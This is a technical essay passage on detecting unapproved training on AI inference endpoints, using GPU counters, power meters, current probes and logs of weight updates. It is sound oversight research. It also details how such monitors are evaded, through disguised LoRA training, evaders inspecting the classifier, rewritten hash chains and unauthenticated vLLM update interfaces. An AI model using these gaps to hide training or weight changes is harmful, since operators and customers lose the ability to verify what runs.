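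A company's books can be entirely correct on route 3, collecting traffic for another model. Z.AI writes that it gathers records of long agent tasks through its developer ecosystem, among other sources, and feeds them back into training. It doesn't say there whether these records include customers' live requests. If a company did reuse such requests, it would properly book the cost of the original answers as cost of sales and the cost of the later training as R&D. Neither entry would show that the data had moved from serving to training or whether the customers had agreed.

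## Telling training from inference by GPU counters

If some GPU-hours match neither the tokens served nor an approved training run, the operator needs another way to find out what the GPUs were doing. NVIDIA's GPUs have counters that measure how busy the chip is, how much memory it is using and how much power it draws. Software can read these counters through NVML, NVIDIA's monitoring interface, without seeing any user's text, so even an operator that restricts access to conversations, as Anthropic does, can use them.

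The method covers only route 1, training on the serving GPUs, because on the other two routes the training runs elsewhere.

### Nine counters, read once a second

Rahman and Tajdari built a classifier that uses nine counters, which every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation provides. Reading them once a second does not measurably slow the GPU.

| Counter | What it measures | What training could change |
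|---|---|---|
| GPU utilisation | Share of time in which any program was running on the GPU | Fewer idle gaps |
| Memory utilisation | Share of time in which the GPU was reading or writing its memory | Little, because decode already keeps memory busy |
| Memory used | Megabytes allocated | A rise, if the trainer allocates memory after the service starts |
| Power draw | Watts | A rise during decode, little change during prefill |
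| Temperature | Degrees Celsius | Follows power with a delay |
| Processor clock and memory clock | Two speeds in megahertz | A drop if the chip reaches a power or heat limit |
| PCIe sent and PCIe received | Traffic between the GPU and the rest of the machine | Training data in, checkpoints out |

GPU utilisation can be high while the GPU does little arithmetic. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) defines it as the percentage of time that at least one kernel (a GPU program) was running during the last sample period, which lasts between a sixth of a second and one second. The counter therefore reads 100% if small kernels run back to back, even if most of the arithmetic units are idle, as they are during decode. According to the *DCGM Metrics Reference* from Harvard's Kempner Institute, it can also stay high while the GPU is only synchronising.

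Power readings can also be unreliable. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested more than 70 GPUs and found that the built-in sensor on the A100 and H100 sampled power during only 25% of the running time. In one test on an A100, the same kernel appeared to draw anything from 80 to 200 watts. Newer software may behave differently, but an operator should check how the sensor samples before relying on short-lived changes in power. Averages over many seconds are safer, as long as the work doesn't repeat in step with the sensor.

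### From readings to a verdict

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre GPU. The GPU trained a model in 867 of the runs and ran inference in 352. In the other 185, it did other work, such as scientific computing or video rendering, or sat idle. They disguised 421 of the training runs.

Their software divides each recording into 30-second windows, with a new window starting every 15 seconds, and calculates 166 numbers, called features, for each. Of these, 117 are ordinary statistics such as the average, the maximum and the standard deviation, with 13 for each counter. Another 15 help to detect repeating patterns by measuring how closely utilisation, power and memory use resemble their own values 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 seconds earlier. The rest include the slope of memory use, the strength of any regular cycle in the power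 draw and the share of time the GPU was idle.

A random forest of 400 decision trees then classifies the window. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, such as whether average power is above a certain value. The trees differ because each learns from a different random sample of the recordings. The forest combines their results into a probability that the GPU was training.

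The classifier needs features that describe changes over time because average levels often look the same for training and inference. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 non-training configurations on an H100. In 101 of them, the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic fell within the range they had measured for training, and some cases of language-model prefill matched training almost exactly. For practical use, they recommend one forest to separate AI work from everything else and another to separate training from inference. The second ignores absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed so that it doesn't just learn the characteristics of particular GPU models.

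To test the classifier, they repeatedly held back a fifth of the runs and trained it on the rest, never splitting one run's windows between the two sets. It classified 98.2% of the held-back windows correctly. It caught 98.9% of the windows from training workloads (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others (its false-alarm rate). With windows shortened to five seconds, its accuracy was still 98.15%. A five-second window holds only five readings, too few to show a slow rhythm, so the classifier must get much of its accuracy from simpler features.

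The test behind the 98.2% figure covered 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, so it must have included nearly all the disguised ones, although the paper and the *WorkloadTruth* documentation both present the figure as a result for undisguised work. The classifier had usually been trained on other runs with the same disguise, so the figure is a fair measure of how well it recognises familiar workloads but a poor guide to how well it would recognise new ones.

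The classifier transferred well to GPU models it had not been trained on. Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, repeating this for each of the nine. It scored 100% on every model except the B200, for which the paper gives 99.4% in one place and 99.8% in another. Classifiers trained on a single GPU model did worse, and those trained on consumer cards often scored below 50% on data-centre GPUs. An operator who wants to train its own classifier should therefore collect recordings from several kinds of data-centre GPU.

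### Training mixed with serving

An endpoint that secretly learns from its users would keep answering requests while it trained. The paper's closest tests to this case are one online learning workload, which trains on data as it arrives, and four workloads that mix training with larger amounts of inference.

| Classifier | Online learning detected | Training mixed with inference detected |
|---|---|---|
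| First version, trained on undisguised work | 57% | 52–60% |
| Hardened, without examples of the workload under test | 100% | 87.3% on average |
| Hardened, with examples of it | 100% | 100% |

The first version classified ordinary workloads well but missed nearly half of this disguised training. A second version, also trained on two rounds of other disguises, did no better, detecting 48–57%. Detection improved when Rahman and Tajdari added features for cumulative energy and for the relationship between power and memory use, and retrained the classifier on more examples.

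"Without examples" is less strict than it sounds, because the classifier could still learn from training mixed with inference, which is closely related to the online learning that was held back. The 100% also comes from a single online-learning workload. The results are good evidence that a classifier can recognise this kind of training after seeing something similar, but weaker evidence that it would recognise a combination of model, serving software and trainer that nobody had recorded.

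The paper also doesn't give a separate false-alarm rate for each version. A classifier that flagged every window would detect 100% of the training and be useless, so we can't fully judge the rise from 57% to 100% without knowing how many more inference-only windows the hardened version flagged. Learning from training that resembles inference could well make a classifier more likely to flag ordinary inference.

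Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguised training over five rounds. Excluding the final round, the hardened classifier detected an average of 95.2% of disguised training from families it had not seen before. In the final round, the evader could inspect an earlier version of the classifier, and detection of unseen families fell to between 43% and 87%. LoRA fine-tuning was the hardest to detect.

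This matters for endpoints because LoRA needs little memory, which makes it the natural choice for training on GPUs that are busy serving. The paper's most optimistic finding is for training spread over several GPUs, where the classifier detected at least 99.6% of unseen disguised training, but a small adapter can be trained on one. Because access to the classifier helped the evader so much, an operator should also keep its trained classifier and alarm thresholds away from anyone who can start jobs on the GPUs.

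### How an endpoint differs from the test runs

Rahman and Tajdari say they did not test serving many users at once. Their 264 language-model inference runs cover models from TinyLlama to DeepSeek-V3, but on a public endpoint requests also arrive irregularly, batches change at every step and traffic varies over the day. The false-alarm rate for such a service is therefore unknown. About a third of the innocent runs had nothing to do with AI, and some of them, such as idle GPUs, should be easy to classify, so the rate for language models alone might be higher than 3.06%.

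The runs were also short, averaging less than three minutes each and totalling about 65 hours. Some features describe how much memory use changes in the first 30 seconds and how soon it levels off. An endpoint may run for weeks, and someone could start training on it long after its memory use had settled. The start-up features would then provide little information about the training.

DeltaServe, which fine-tunes adapters in an endpoint's spare capacity, illustrates what ordinary co-serving would look like. In one test, it trained on 1,797 tokens a second across four A100s, or about 450 per GPU, while meeting its latency targets (Chen and colleagues). The backward pass starts after every 256 tokens, so each GPU would run nearly two passes a second if it handled its own share. Counters read once a second can't show the individual passes, so the training would appear only as a change in the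 averages.

Memory use would be an even weaker sign of training. For an 8-billion-parameter model, DeltaServe stores about 0.25 MB of activations per training token, or 64 MB for a 256-token batch. The trainer maps its buffers when the service starts, so memory use could then remain constant whether or not the GPU was training.

On an ordinary endpoint, power and GPU activity fall when traffic falls. A trainer like DeltaServe, which trains mainly when traffic is light, would keep them higher than the traffic could explain, especially at night. An operator is therefore likely to learn more by comparing the counters with the request log than by looking at the counters alone.

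### Eighty-eight false alarms a day

A day contains 2,880 separate 30-second windows, so at a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, a GPU that never trains would produce about 88 alarms a day. The 512-GPU endpoint from the accounting example would produce about 45,000. The paper starts a new window every 15 seconds, which would double both numbers.

Most of these alarms would be false even if some training were going on. If training took place in 100 of every 10,000 windows, the classifier would correctly flag about 99 of them, but it would also flag about 303 of the 9,900 windows without training. Only about one alarm in four would be correct. In the paper's test, 97% of alarms were correct because more than half of the windows came from training runs.

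An operator can raise the classifier's probability threshold for an alarm, which reduces false alarms but misses more training. The operator can also wait for several alarms before acting. If errors in different windows were independent, a GPU running only inference would produce an average of 3.7 alarms an hour, with a standard deviation of 1.9. The chance of 12 or more in one hour would be about 1 in 3,000. An operator who investigated only such hours would investigate each of these GPUs needlessly about once every four months.

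| Activity on one GPU | Expected alarms per hour | Expected alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 3.7 | 88 |
| Training in one window in 20, with 98.9% of those windows detected | 9.4 | 226 |
| Training all the time, with 57% of windows detected | 68 | 1,642 |

Continuous training would stand out even if the classifier caught only 57% of it, the share of online learning that the first version caught. Occasional training would usually raise fewer than 12 alarms in an hour, but it would be obvious over a day, with 226 alarms instead of the normal 88, a difference of about 15 standard deviations. Training on a few requests in every window is harder to catch by counting alarms, because each window might look almost like normal inference.

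This arithmetic assumes that errors are independent, and they probably aren't. A classifier makes mistakes because some workloads resemble training, and a workload that resembles training now will probably still do so in 30 seconds. The paper's corpus had 56 non-training workloads by one of its counts. If the classifier always misjudged two of them and never the others, its false-alarm rate would be about 3.6%, close to the reported figure. An endpoint running one of those two workloads would set off an alarm in every window, while endpoints running the others would set off none. Overlapping windows also make errors less independent because they share half their readings.

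The effect can be large even if the correlation is weak. If any two windows have errors with correlation ρ, the variance of the number of alarms in n windows is

n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where p is the false-alarm rate. For 120 windows and a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation rises from 1.9 to 6.8 alarms. Twelve alarms in an hour would then be only 1.2 standard deviations above the average, and innocent GPUs would reach that number fairly often.

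The operator should measure how often the classifier flags the endpoint for training before anyone has a reason to suspect it. A good baseline covers several weeks and compares similar periods, such as Monday mornings with similar traffic. If the endpoint normally triggers 300 alarms a day because its users send long documents, another day with 300 alarms is not evidence of training. A rise to 500 with no change in traffic would be worth investigating. The operator has to record a new baseline after each change of model, serving software or GPU, and has to be confident that nobody was training while the baseline was recorded.

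With a baseline, the operator can also use absolute levels. Rahman and Tajdari drop these from their second forest so that the classifier works on any GPU, but an operator knows its own GPU, model and traffic. An endpoint usually runs identical copies of the model on many GPUs, so the operator can compare each GPU with the others as well as with its own earlier readings. This would catch training on a few of the GPUs, but not training that has run on all of them since before the baseline began.

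When a GPU looks suspicious, the operator can stop sending it requests for a few minutes and watch the counters. Once the last answers are complete, a GPU that only serves requests should be nearly idle. DeltaServe can run batches of only training samples when no requests are waiting, so it would keep the GPU busy. The test covers only what ran during those minutes, but it doesn't depend on a classifier.

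### WorkloadTruth

*WorkloadTruth*, the open-source tool for checking job labels, classifies a GPU's work as training, inference or idle. One of its documented purposes is to catch an endpoint that starts training on live traffic without sign-off. The developers credit Rahman and Tajdari with the basic technique, but the tool uses fixed rules instead of a random forest. According to the documentation, Rahman and Tajdari never published their trained model or data, and the developers had no NVIDIA GPU to collect their own data with.

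By default, the tool takes ten readings, one second apart. In the documentation's example of a training job, the tool bases its verdict on four rules. The table shows how these rules apply to a busy endpoint whose serving software reserves its memory at start-up.

| Sign of training | Threshold | Busy endpoint with steady load | The same endpoint, also training an adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| High average GPU utilisation | At least 65% | Met | Met |
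| Steady utilisation | Standard deviation of at most 15 percentage points | Met | Met |
| Growing memory use | At least 5 MiB per reading | Not met | Not met, if the trainer also reserves its memory at the start |
| Steady power draw | Standard deviation of at most 25 watts | Probably met | Probably met |

A busy endpoint that only answers requests would meet the first two rules for training because a kernel is almost always running, and with steady traffic it would probably meet the power rule too. At quieter times, the same endpoint might look like inference because its utilisation would rise and fall, so an increase in traffic alone could change its classification to training.

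The memory rule does not reliably distinguish training from inference. Serving software such as vLLM normally reserves most of the GPU's memory when it starts and manages the KV cache inside that reserve, so the memory-used counter stays flat as conversations start and end. The counter would also stay flat if an adapter were trained with buffers mapped at start-up, as in DeltaServe.

Software that doesn't reserve memory has the opposite problem. In the LLaMA 2-13B example, each token adds about 0.8 MB to the cache, so a net increase of seven tokens between readings would meet the rule, and a single long answer could produce that increase.

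Real training would not meet the memory rule for long either. Growth of 5 MiB a second is about 18 GB an hour, which would fill an empty 80 GB GPU in little more than four hours. The training example in the documentation grows by 120 MiB per reading, so at one reading a second it would fill the GPU in about 11 minutes. Training software usually allocates most of its memory in the first few steps, after which its memory use stays level. A rule that looks for growth is useful at the start of a job but of little use once the job has been running for hours.

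The documentation doesn't explain how the tool combines the four rules, but no simple combination would work for this endpoint. If the tool reported training whenever three rules were met, it would flag the endpoint throughout its busy hours even when no training was happening. If it required all four, it would miss the adapter training. Either way, it would give the same answer with or without the training. The fixed 25-watt threshold for power swings is also a problem, because a swing of that size is large for a laptop chip but small for a GPU that can draw 700 watts.

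The developers' own benchmark uses synthetic readings designed to resemble each kind of work, with 300 trials per category, so it does not establish how the tool performs on real endpoints.

| Synthetic workload | Correct when undisguised | Correct when disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 100% | 0% |
| Inference | 100% | 100% |
| Idle | 100% | 100% |

The 100% for undisguised work shows that the rules separate the kinds of readings the developers had in mind, but not that real GPUs produce such readings. The 0% is more informative, because a tool that fails on its own simplified version of disguised training is unlikely to do better on real disguised training. The documentation notes that the 66.7% average for disguised work hides this failure. It also warns against comparing these results directly with Rahman and Tajdari's, which come from real hardware.

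The tool's log is more useful than its verdicts. In continuous mode, the tool logs an entry for every window and adds a hash, which is a short code calculated from that entry and the previous entry's hash. If someone edits an old entry, its hash no longer matches, and every later hash depends on the wrong value. A command recalculates the hashes and reports the first mismatch.

This protects the log from careless or partial editing. But anyone can calculate a hash, so someone who controls the machine could change an entry and recalculate the rest of the chain. Deleting only the latest entries would also leave a valid, shorter chain. An operator could detect both changes by sending the latest hash to a separate machine every few minutes, since the altered log would no longer match the stored hash. The operator should also check for missing periods, because the log can't record what happened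 while the tool was off.

An intact log proves what the tool concluded at the time, but that conclusion may have been wrong. The developers acknowledge this and rightly advise users to treat a result as "a signal to investigate, not a verdict". For a busy endpoint, the recorded averages and variations would probably be more useful to an investigator than the label.

### What finer counters add

NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) provides more detailed measurements, including memory activity, tensor core activity (tensor cores do most of a model's matrix arithmetic), and traffic over NVLink (the fast connection between GPUs in a server). NVIDIA describes these metrics as suitable for continuous monitoring and for comparing copies of an application, with low overhead. The metrics are averages over an interval, so they don't identify which kernel caused the activity.

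NVML has offered similar metrics since 2022 for Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, and newer generations. NVIDIA's *GPM Functions* says readings should be more than 100 milliseconds apart. Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026) explain in *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* that the counters accumulate continuously between readings, so they do not miss short bursts. They are therefore better suited to detecting brief backward passes than the power sensor that Yang and colleagues tested.

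Tensor-core activity separates decode from training much better than GPU utilisation does, because decode keeps the GPU occupied without using much of its arithmetic capacity. However, tensor-core activity doesn't separate prefill from training. The Kempner Institute's *Workload Classification & Health States* describes a monitoring tool that sorts GPU work into 12 categories. One category requires tensor cores to be active at least 50% of the time and the GPU's processors at least 60%, and the page describes it as covering both training and large-scale inference.

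An operator can also divide the number of operations a GPU performs by the number of tokens it serves. Tensor-core activity gives a rough estimate of the operations, and the request log gives the number of tokens. A GPU that only serves does about 2N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters. If it also trained on one token in ten, at 6N operations each, the total per served token would rise by 30%. Dividing by tokens removes the effect of traffic volume, so busy and quiet hours would no longer hide the increase.

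For DeltaServe, training on 450 tokens a second would take about 2.2 × 10¹³ operations a second on each GPU, including the parts of the forward pass that it repeats to save memory. That is about 7% of the A100's maximum rate for 16-bit arithmetic, and an increase of that size should be visible against a good baseline. Training on one request in a hundred would add 3%, which a change in prompt length or in the use of cached text could easily mask.

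Traffic between GPUs can reveal training that uses several of them. If each GPU in a server runs its own copy of an 8-billion-parameter model, serving ordinary requests requires little data exchange between GPUs, so regular bursts over NVLink would be a strong sign that they were averaging gradients. If the service splits one large model across the GPUs, they already exchange data to serve requests, so the operator has to look for a change in the amount or timing of the traffic.

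Rahman and Tajdari attribute their classifier's success at recognising multi-GPU training partly to patterns in NVLink traffic, but none of their nine counters measures that traffic. The classifier could have detected these patterns only indirectly, for example through pauses in power or utilisation while GPUs waited for one another. Measuring NVLink traffic directly might therefore improve on their results.

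Nsight Compute, NVIDIA's tool for debugging kernels, gives still finer detail, with performance counters for each kernel. Rahman and Tajdari put the running time added by a monitoring system based on it at 1,200–5,300%, which means the work would take 13 to 54 times as long. An operator could use such a tool on a copy of the workload in a test environment, but not on an endpoint where users are waiting for answers.

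### Whether the readings are genuine

All these methods assume that the software reports the true counter values. This is reasonable if an engineer without administrator rights has started an unapproved job, or if a cloud provider is watching a customer who can't alter the underlying machine. It is much less reasonable if the person hiding the training controls the machine, because they could falsify the readings, replace the classifier or switch it off.

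An outside auditor faces the same difficulty with a dishonest operator. Rahman and Tajdari say their results would hold in that case only with three protections: counters the operator can't alter, signed readings the auditor can authenticate, and proof that the machine is running the genuine monitoring software. They tested the classifier but left the protections to hardware designers.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) looks for signals that remain useful when neither the machine nor the GPU's own counters can be trusted. It measures timing and memory behaviour to estimate whether a GPU is busy. This could reveal that a GPU declared idle is in use, but an inference endpoint is supposed to be busy, so activity alone wouldn't distinguish training from serving. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) avoids the GPU's own readings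 by attaching a verifier-owned current probe to the GPU's power supply.

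## Detecting training with a power meter

A dishonest operator can falsify GPU counters because its own software reports them. A power meter on the supply cable measures the electricity passing through it regardless of what that software reports, and someone other than the operator can own the meter and seal it against tampering.

A data-centre landlord might want to detect training with a power meter because it rents out space, power and cooling but often has no login on its tenants' machines. It also has to worry about large training runs because they can make power demand swing enough to disturb the grid. A customer whose contract forbids training on its requests can't enter the building, so it would have to rely on the landlord or an auditor. Most of the research concerns inspectors, who would check whether an operator complies with a law or international agreement.

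### Why training has a rhythm

When GPUs train one model together, their power draw is high while they compute and falls while they exchange gradients. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, put the computing phase at 55–80% of each cycle. In *EasyRider*'s example, a job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while communicating. The cycle often takes about a second, but *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measurements of real jobs with cycles lasting from one second to tens of seconds.

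Inference power also fluctuates, sometimes a lot, but usually without a steady rhythm, because requests arrive at irregular times. A spectrum makes this difference visible by showing how strongly the power varies at each frequency, in hertz (Hz, cycles per second). Synchronised training produces a narrow peak near 1 Hz, while the variation from inference covers a broad range of frequencies.

### A simulated data centre

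Tom Kimpson, Mauricio Baker and Emlyn Graham tested this idea with simulated power readings in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, published in October 2026. One main job accounts for 90% of the simulated facility's peak power. Four small training runs share another 5%, and four fine-tuning jobs share the last 5%. The main job is inference in the innocent version and training in the other, and the eight background jobs run in both.

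The main simulated training run repeats its cycle 0.5 to 1.5 times a second, and its power drops by about 30% during communication. This drop is much smaller than the 80% in the EasyRider example, which in this respect makes the simulated training harder to detect. The training figures come from Ko and Zhu, who based them on published measurements but could only roughly compare the results with real power traces, because operators keep facility-scale data private.

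The inference model has weaker support because Kimpson, Baker and Graham built it from published descriptions of how serving software works and have not checked it against real traces. They deliberately made its fluctuations large, so that inference varies more than training in the frequency range that matters.

Steps in real training don't all take the same time. Every step waits for the slowest GPU, so one overheating chip or congested network link can slow the whole run by tens of per cent, for anything from tens of seconds to hours. The simulated step frequency therefore drifts away from its usual value and gradually returns. A test that looks for one sharp peak over a whole recording then works poorly, because the drift moves the peak and spreads its power over many frequencies.

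### Following a rhythm that drifts

The detector follows the moving peak with the Viterbi algorithm, which efficiently finds the best path through a grid. Researchers have also used it in sonar and in searches for gravitational waves.

The detector cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and calculates a spectrum for each. For each of 23 bins between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, it calculates the contrast L, the natural logarithm of the bin's power divided by the median power in that frame. A bin with 2.7 times the median power has an L of about 1. Dividing by the median prevents a general rise in power from looking like a rhythm.

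A path takes one bin from each frame, and its score is

V = (sum of L along the path − λ × number of bins moved) / number of frames

with λ set to 1. A path that follows a real peak collects a high L in nearly every frame and moves only a little. A path that jumps about to collect random peaks loses a point for each bin it moves. There are about 10⁴⁹ possible paths, but the algorithm keeps only the best path to each bin as it goes from frame to frame, which takes about 19,000 comparisons.

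Even a recording of pure inference has a best path, so the detector needs a threshold for V. Kimpson, Baker and Graham set it so that 1% of recordings without training exceed it. At that threshold, the tracker detected 100% of training runs when the rhythm drifted by up to 0.4 Hz and 96% when it drifted by 1.5 Hz. The better of two standard tests for a fixed frequency detected 98% without drift, but only 59% with 0.1 Hz of drift and 23% with 0.4 Hz. Each result is based on 200 recordings with training and 200 without, so the 1% false-alarm rate is based on only two recordings.

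The meter can be fairly simple, but it has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Averaging over a full second was just as bad, because it cancels out the high and low phases of a one-second cycle. A meter that filters out fast changes before sampling would need about 3.4 readings a second. A billing meter that records one value every 15 minutes would be useless.

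The tracker covers cycles of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. An inspector would have to also search lower frequencies and use longer frames to find slower jobs.

### Watching for a whole day

A day contains 288 five-minute recordings, so a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day. Kimpson, Baker and Graham therefore combine the recordings into one test. For each recording, they estimate p, the probability that a recording made without any training running would score at least as high, and calculate 1/(2√p). They multiply these numbers as the day goes on and raise an alarm when the product passes 1,000.

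A recording with p = 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, so five such recordings in a row would raise an alarm. When no training is taking place, three quarters of recordings multiply the total by less than 1, which keeps it low. In 2,000 simulated days without training, the test raised three false alarms, close to the intended rate of 0.1%.

They also simulated operators who know how the detector works and try to hide their training from it. The test still caught at least 87% of these runs within a day, even with the most effective hiding strategy they found. Most of the runs it missed would have gone undetected however long it ran. Operators who hid their training needed 93–267% more compute to reach the same result, though better tuning reduced the lower figure to 81%. The extra compute was measured on a model of only 30 million parameters, so it may be different for large models.

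The extra cost could deter a developer from hiding a very large run, but it would hardly matter for a small one. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens would take about 34 hours on one H100 running at 40% of its rated speed. At $3 an hour, that is roughly $100, and doubling it would bring the total to only $200.

### An alarm shows a rhythm, not training

The meter records how power changes, so any load with the same rhythm as training can raise an alarm. In a separate simulation, Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested three classifiers on five kinds of load that did not train a model. Each classifier labelled at least 97% of the recordings of each kind as training. The five included a program unrelated to AI that repeated a similar cycle, a GPU's own power controller, and inference with requests arriving in regular waves.

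Regular waves are a realistic problem for an endpoint, since customers may send requests in scheduled batches. As with GPU counters, an inspector would need a baseline measured when no training is running, and should treat any later alarm as a reason to ask for the job records.

Approved training can also show no rhythm in a facility's power draw. *EasyRider* describes equipment that protects the grid by turning a rack's sudden power swings into gradual changes over tens of seconds. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that smoothing software entirely removed the training pulses from a large cluster's power draw. Before taking a steady power reading as evidence that no training is happening, an inspector needs to know what smoothing the facility uses.

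Total energy use is a poor substitute for the rhythm of power draw. Kimpson, Baker and Graham estimate in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), from measurements on A100s, that in the worst case energy readings could fail to reveal hidden computing equal to between 0.41 and 1.16 times a machine's declared capacity.

### Measuring at the GPU itself

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Simone Gargiulo and Gabriel Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 and took about 10 million readings a second. Their 930 five-second recordings cover 17 language models of 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 kinds of non-AI work, counting an idle GPU as one. A classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

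The probe detected training from the optimiser update. The GPU mostly moves data during this step, so it draws less power than in the forward and backward passes, and the dip has a recognisable spectrum. The probe can therefore detect training even on a single GPU. It can also sample more slowly, since accuracy was still about 95% with 1/256 as many readings.

Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded four kinds of disguised training and tested the classifier on each kind after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99% of three kinds but only 48–88% of the fourth, which used LoRA. Adding a rule that detects the optimiser's dip raised this to at least 98%, but caused some false alarms on recordings that had not been used to set the rule's threshold.

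These results may not carry over to a real endpoint, because the inference recordings contained only prompt processing (prefill), and a real endpoint spends much of its time on decode. Decode is memory-bound, and the optimiser update probably is too, so the two could look more alike than prefill and training do. Gargiulo and Kulp didn't test this. Equipment costs would also rise with the number of GPUs, since an endpoint with 512 GPUs would need 512 probes.

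*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, by Saleh Monfared and colleagues, describes another approach, for an inspector who trusts neither the GPU nor its host machine. The inspector sends the GPU problems, such as large matrix multiplications, and times the answers, which arrive late if another program is using the same parts of the chip. In a second test, the inspector fills part of the GPU's memory with random data and asks questions that require reading it. On an H100, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data had been moved to the host machine's memory.

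Monfared and colleagues ran the tests alongside language-model inference but not training, and they give no false-alarm rates. On a busy endpoint, the puzzles would always compete with other work. The memory test is more promising because it limits what else can fit on the GPU, but the version they tested used 60 GB. That would leave 20 GB on an 80 GB H100. An 8-billion-parameter model needs 16 GB for its weights, and the remaining 4 GB would be too little for the KV cache of a busy service. With a smaller block of test data, full fine-tuning would still have trouble fitting, but a LoRA adapter needs only 0.64 GB, which could fit in the space reserved for the cache.

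### How large a run would show up at an endpoint

The facility study comes closest to answering this, but it tested few training runs of intermediate size, between those that dominate the building's power draw and those too small to matter.

| Training run's share of peak power | Rest of the load | Result in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Small training and fine-tuning jobs | At least 96% detected |
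| 50% | Unrelated work | All detected |
| 20% | Other training and fine-tuning jobs | All detected |
| 1.25% for each small job | Mostly inference | Counted as innocent |

The 20% result doesn't show that the tracker would find a run of that size on an endpoint that otherwise only serves requests, because the other jobs were training too and their rhythms could have triggered the alarm. The last row is the most relevant to an unapproved fine-tuning job, but the simulation includes such jobs in its innocent recordings, so the threshold is set to ignore them. The strength of a peak in the spectrum is proportional to the square of the power swing, so a training run with 1.25% of the power produces a peak about 5,000 times weaker than one with 90%.

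A meter could therefore plausibly reveal a training run that keeps many GPUs synchronised and uses at least half of the power the meter measures. On the 512-GPU endpoint, such a run would need about 256 GPUs if one meter covers the whole service, or about 32 GPUs in the same rack if each 64-GPU rack has its own meter.

The true detection limit could be lower, because Kimpson, Baker and Graham model inference as a single large service, whereas an endpoint often runs many separate copies of a model. Fluctuations in the copies' power draw partly cancel, so the total for 512 independent copies would fluctuate about 23 times less, relative to its mean, than the power draw of one copy. A smaller training run might then be detectable.

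LoRA would be much harder to detect, whatever its share of the load. Suppose eight GPUs exchange gradients over network links of 400 gigabits a second. In full fine-tuning of the 8-billion-parameter model, each exchange would take about 0.6 seconds, long enough to cause a visible drop in power if the GPUs wait for it. With the 40-million-parameter adapter, each exchange would take about 3 milliseconds. Training on a single GPU involves no exchange, and Kimpson, Baker and Graham found that the training rhythm on one A100 changed a draw of about 370 watts by only a few watts. A system like DeltaServe, which fits training around users' requests, would also probably lack a steady rhythm.

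One advantage of a building's meter over counters on the serving GPUs is that it also covers any other machines in the building. If someone trains on those machines and loads the new weights into the endpoint (route 2), or uses collected traffic to train a different model (route 3), the training could show up on the meter. The readings would not show whose data was used, and they would be of little use in a building where the operator is also allowed to train.

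All the facility-scale detection rates come from simulation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham plan to repeat the work with an external meter on real multi-GPU training, but they did not yet have the hardware.

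## Recording and proving which weights are served

New weights normally reach an endpoint through commands to its serving software, so the operator can record which weights are in use by logging those commands, and can check the log against its list of approved changes. GPU counters and power meters can show that a machine is training, but not which weights an endpoint is using to answer requests.

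vLLM and SGLang are two widely used open-source serving programs. Both can replace a model's weights without restarting, which is what someone on route 2, training elsewhere and loading the new weights into the endpoint, needs to do.

### How a running server gets new weights

The feature exists mainly for reinforcement learning, such as Cursor's training loops, where answers must come from the latest or nearly the latest weights. The trainer therefore sends new weights to the server after every training step or every few steps. Restarting a large model each time would take too long. *Fast Engine Recovery* (2026), from SGLang's parent organisation LMSYS, reports that loading the weights of a trillion-parameter model took about 495 seconds.

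Hao, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *Native RL APIs in vLLM*, describe a standard procedure:

1. The trainer opens a connection to the server, once, before training begins.
2. A start command prepares the server for new weights.
3. One or more update commands transfer the weights.
4. A finish command completes the change, for instance by converting the weights to a format with fewer bits.

The trainer usually pauses the server during the transfer. In "keep" mode, the server holds unfinished requests and resumes them afterwards, so customers don't have to resend them. At most, customers would notice a delay partway through an answer, with the old weights generating the text before it and the new weights generating the rest.

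That delay depends on how the weights are transferred. For Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model of about 1 TB, LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) reports that an update takes several minutes through files on disk, about 50 seconds by network broadcast and about 1.2 seconds by direct transfer between machines. If the trainer and server share a GPU, the weights need not cross the network. SGLang's guide to reinforcement learning also describes a setting that selects which model to update, the main model or the draft model used in speculative decoding. A log should record that choice, because updating only the draft model should leave the answers unchanged.

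LoRA adapters are easier to change because they are small. vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* describes a command that loads an adapter into a running server, given a name and a file path, and a `load_inplace` option that replaces an adapter's weights while keeping its name. An optional plugin can also load an adapter the first time a user's request names it. A list of adapter names is therefore poor evidence that the adapters have stayed the same.

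### Who can make the change

vLLM accepts weight updates over its ordinary web interface only if the operator has set `VLLM_SERVER_DEV_MODE=1`, according to vLLM's *Weight Transfer*. vLLM's *Security* tells operators never to use that setting in production. The API key that protects ordinary requests doesn't protect the update command, so anyone who could reach such a server over the network could replace its model.

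vLLM also has an optional second interface, gRPC, on a separate port. It has no authentication either, and it can start weight updates if the operator has configured them. An operator who checked only for development mode could overlook it.

| Change | vLLM | SGLang |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the weights | Development mode must be on; the API key gives no protection | Needs a separate administrator key |
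| Load an adapter by command | LoRA and runtime loading must both be on; the ordinary API key applies, if there is one | Needs a separate administrator key |

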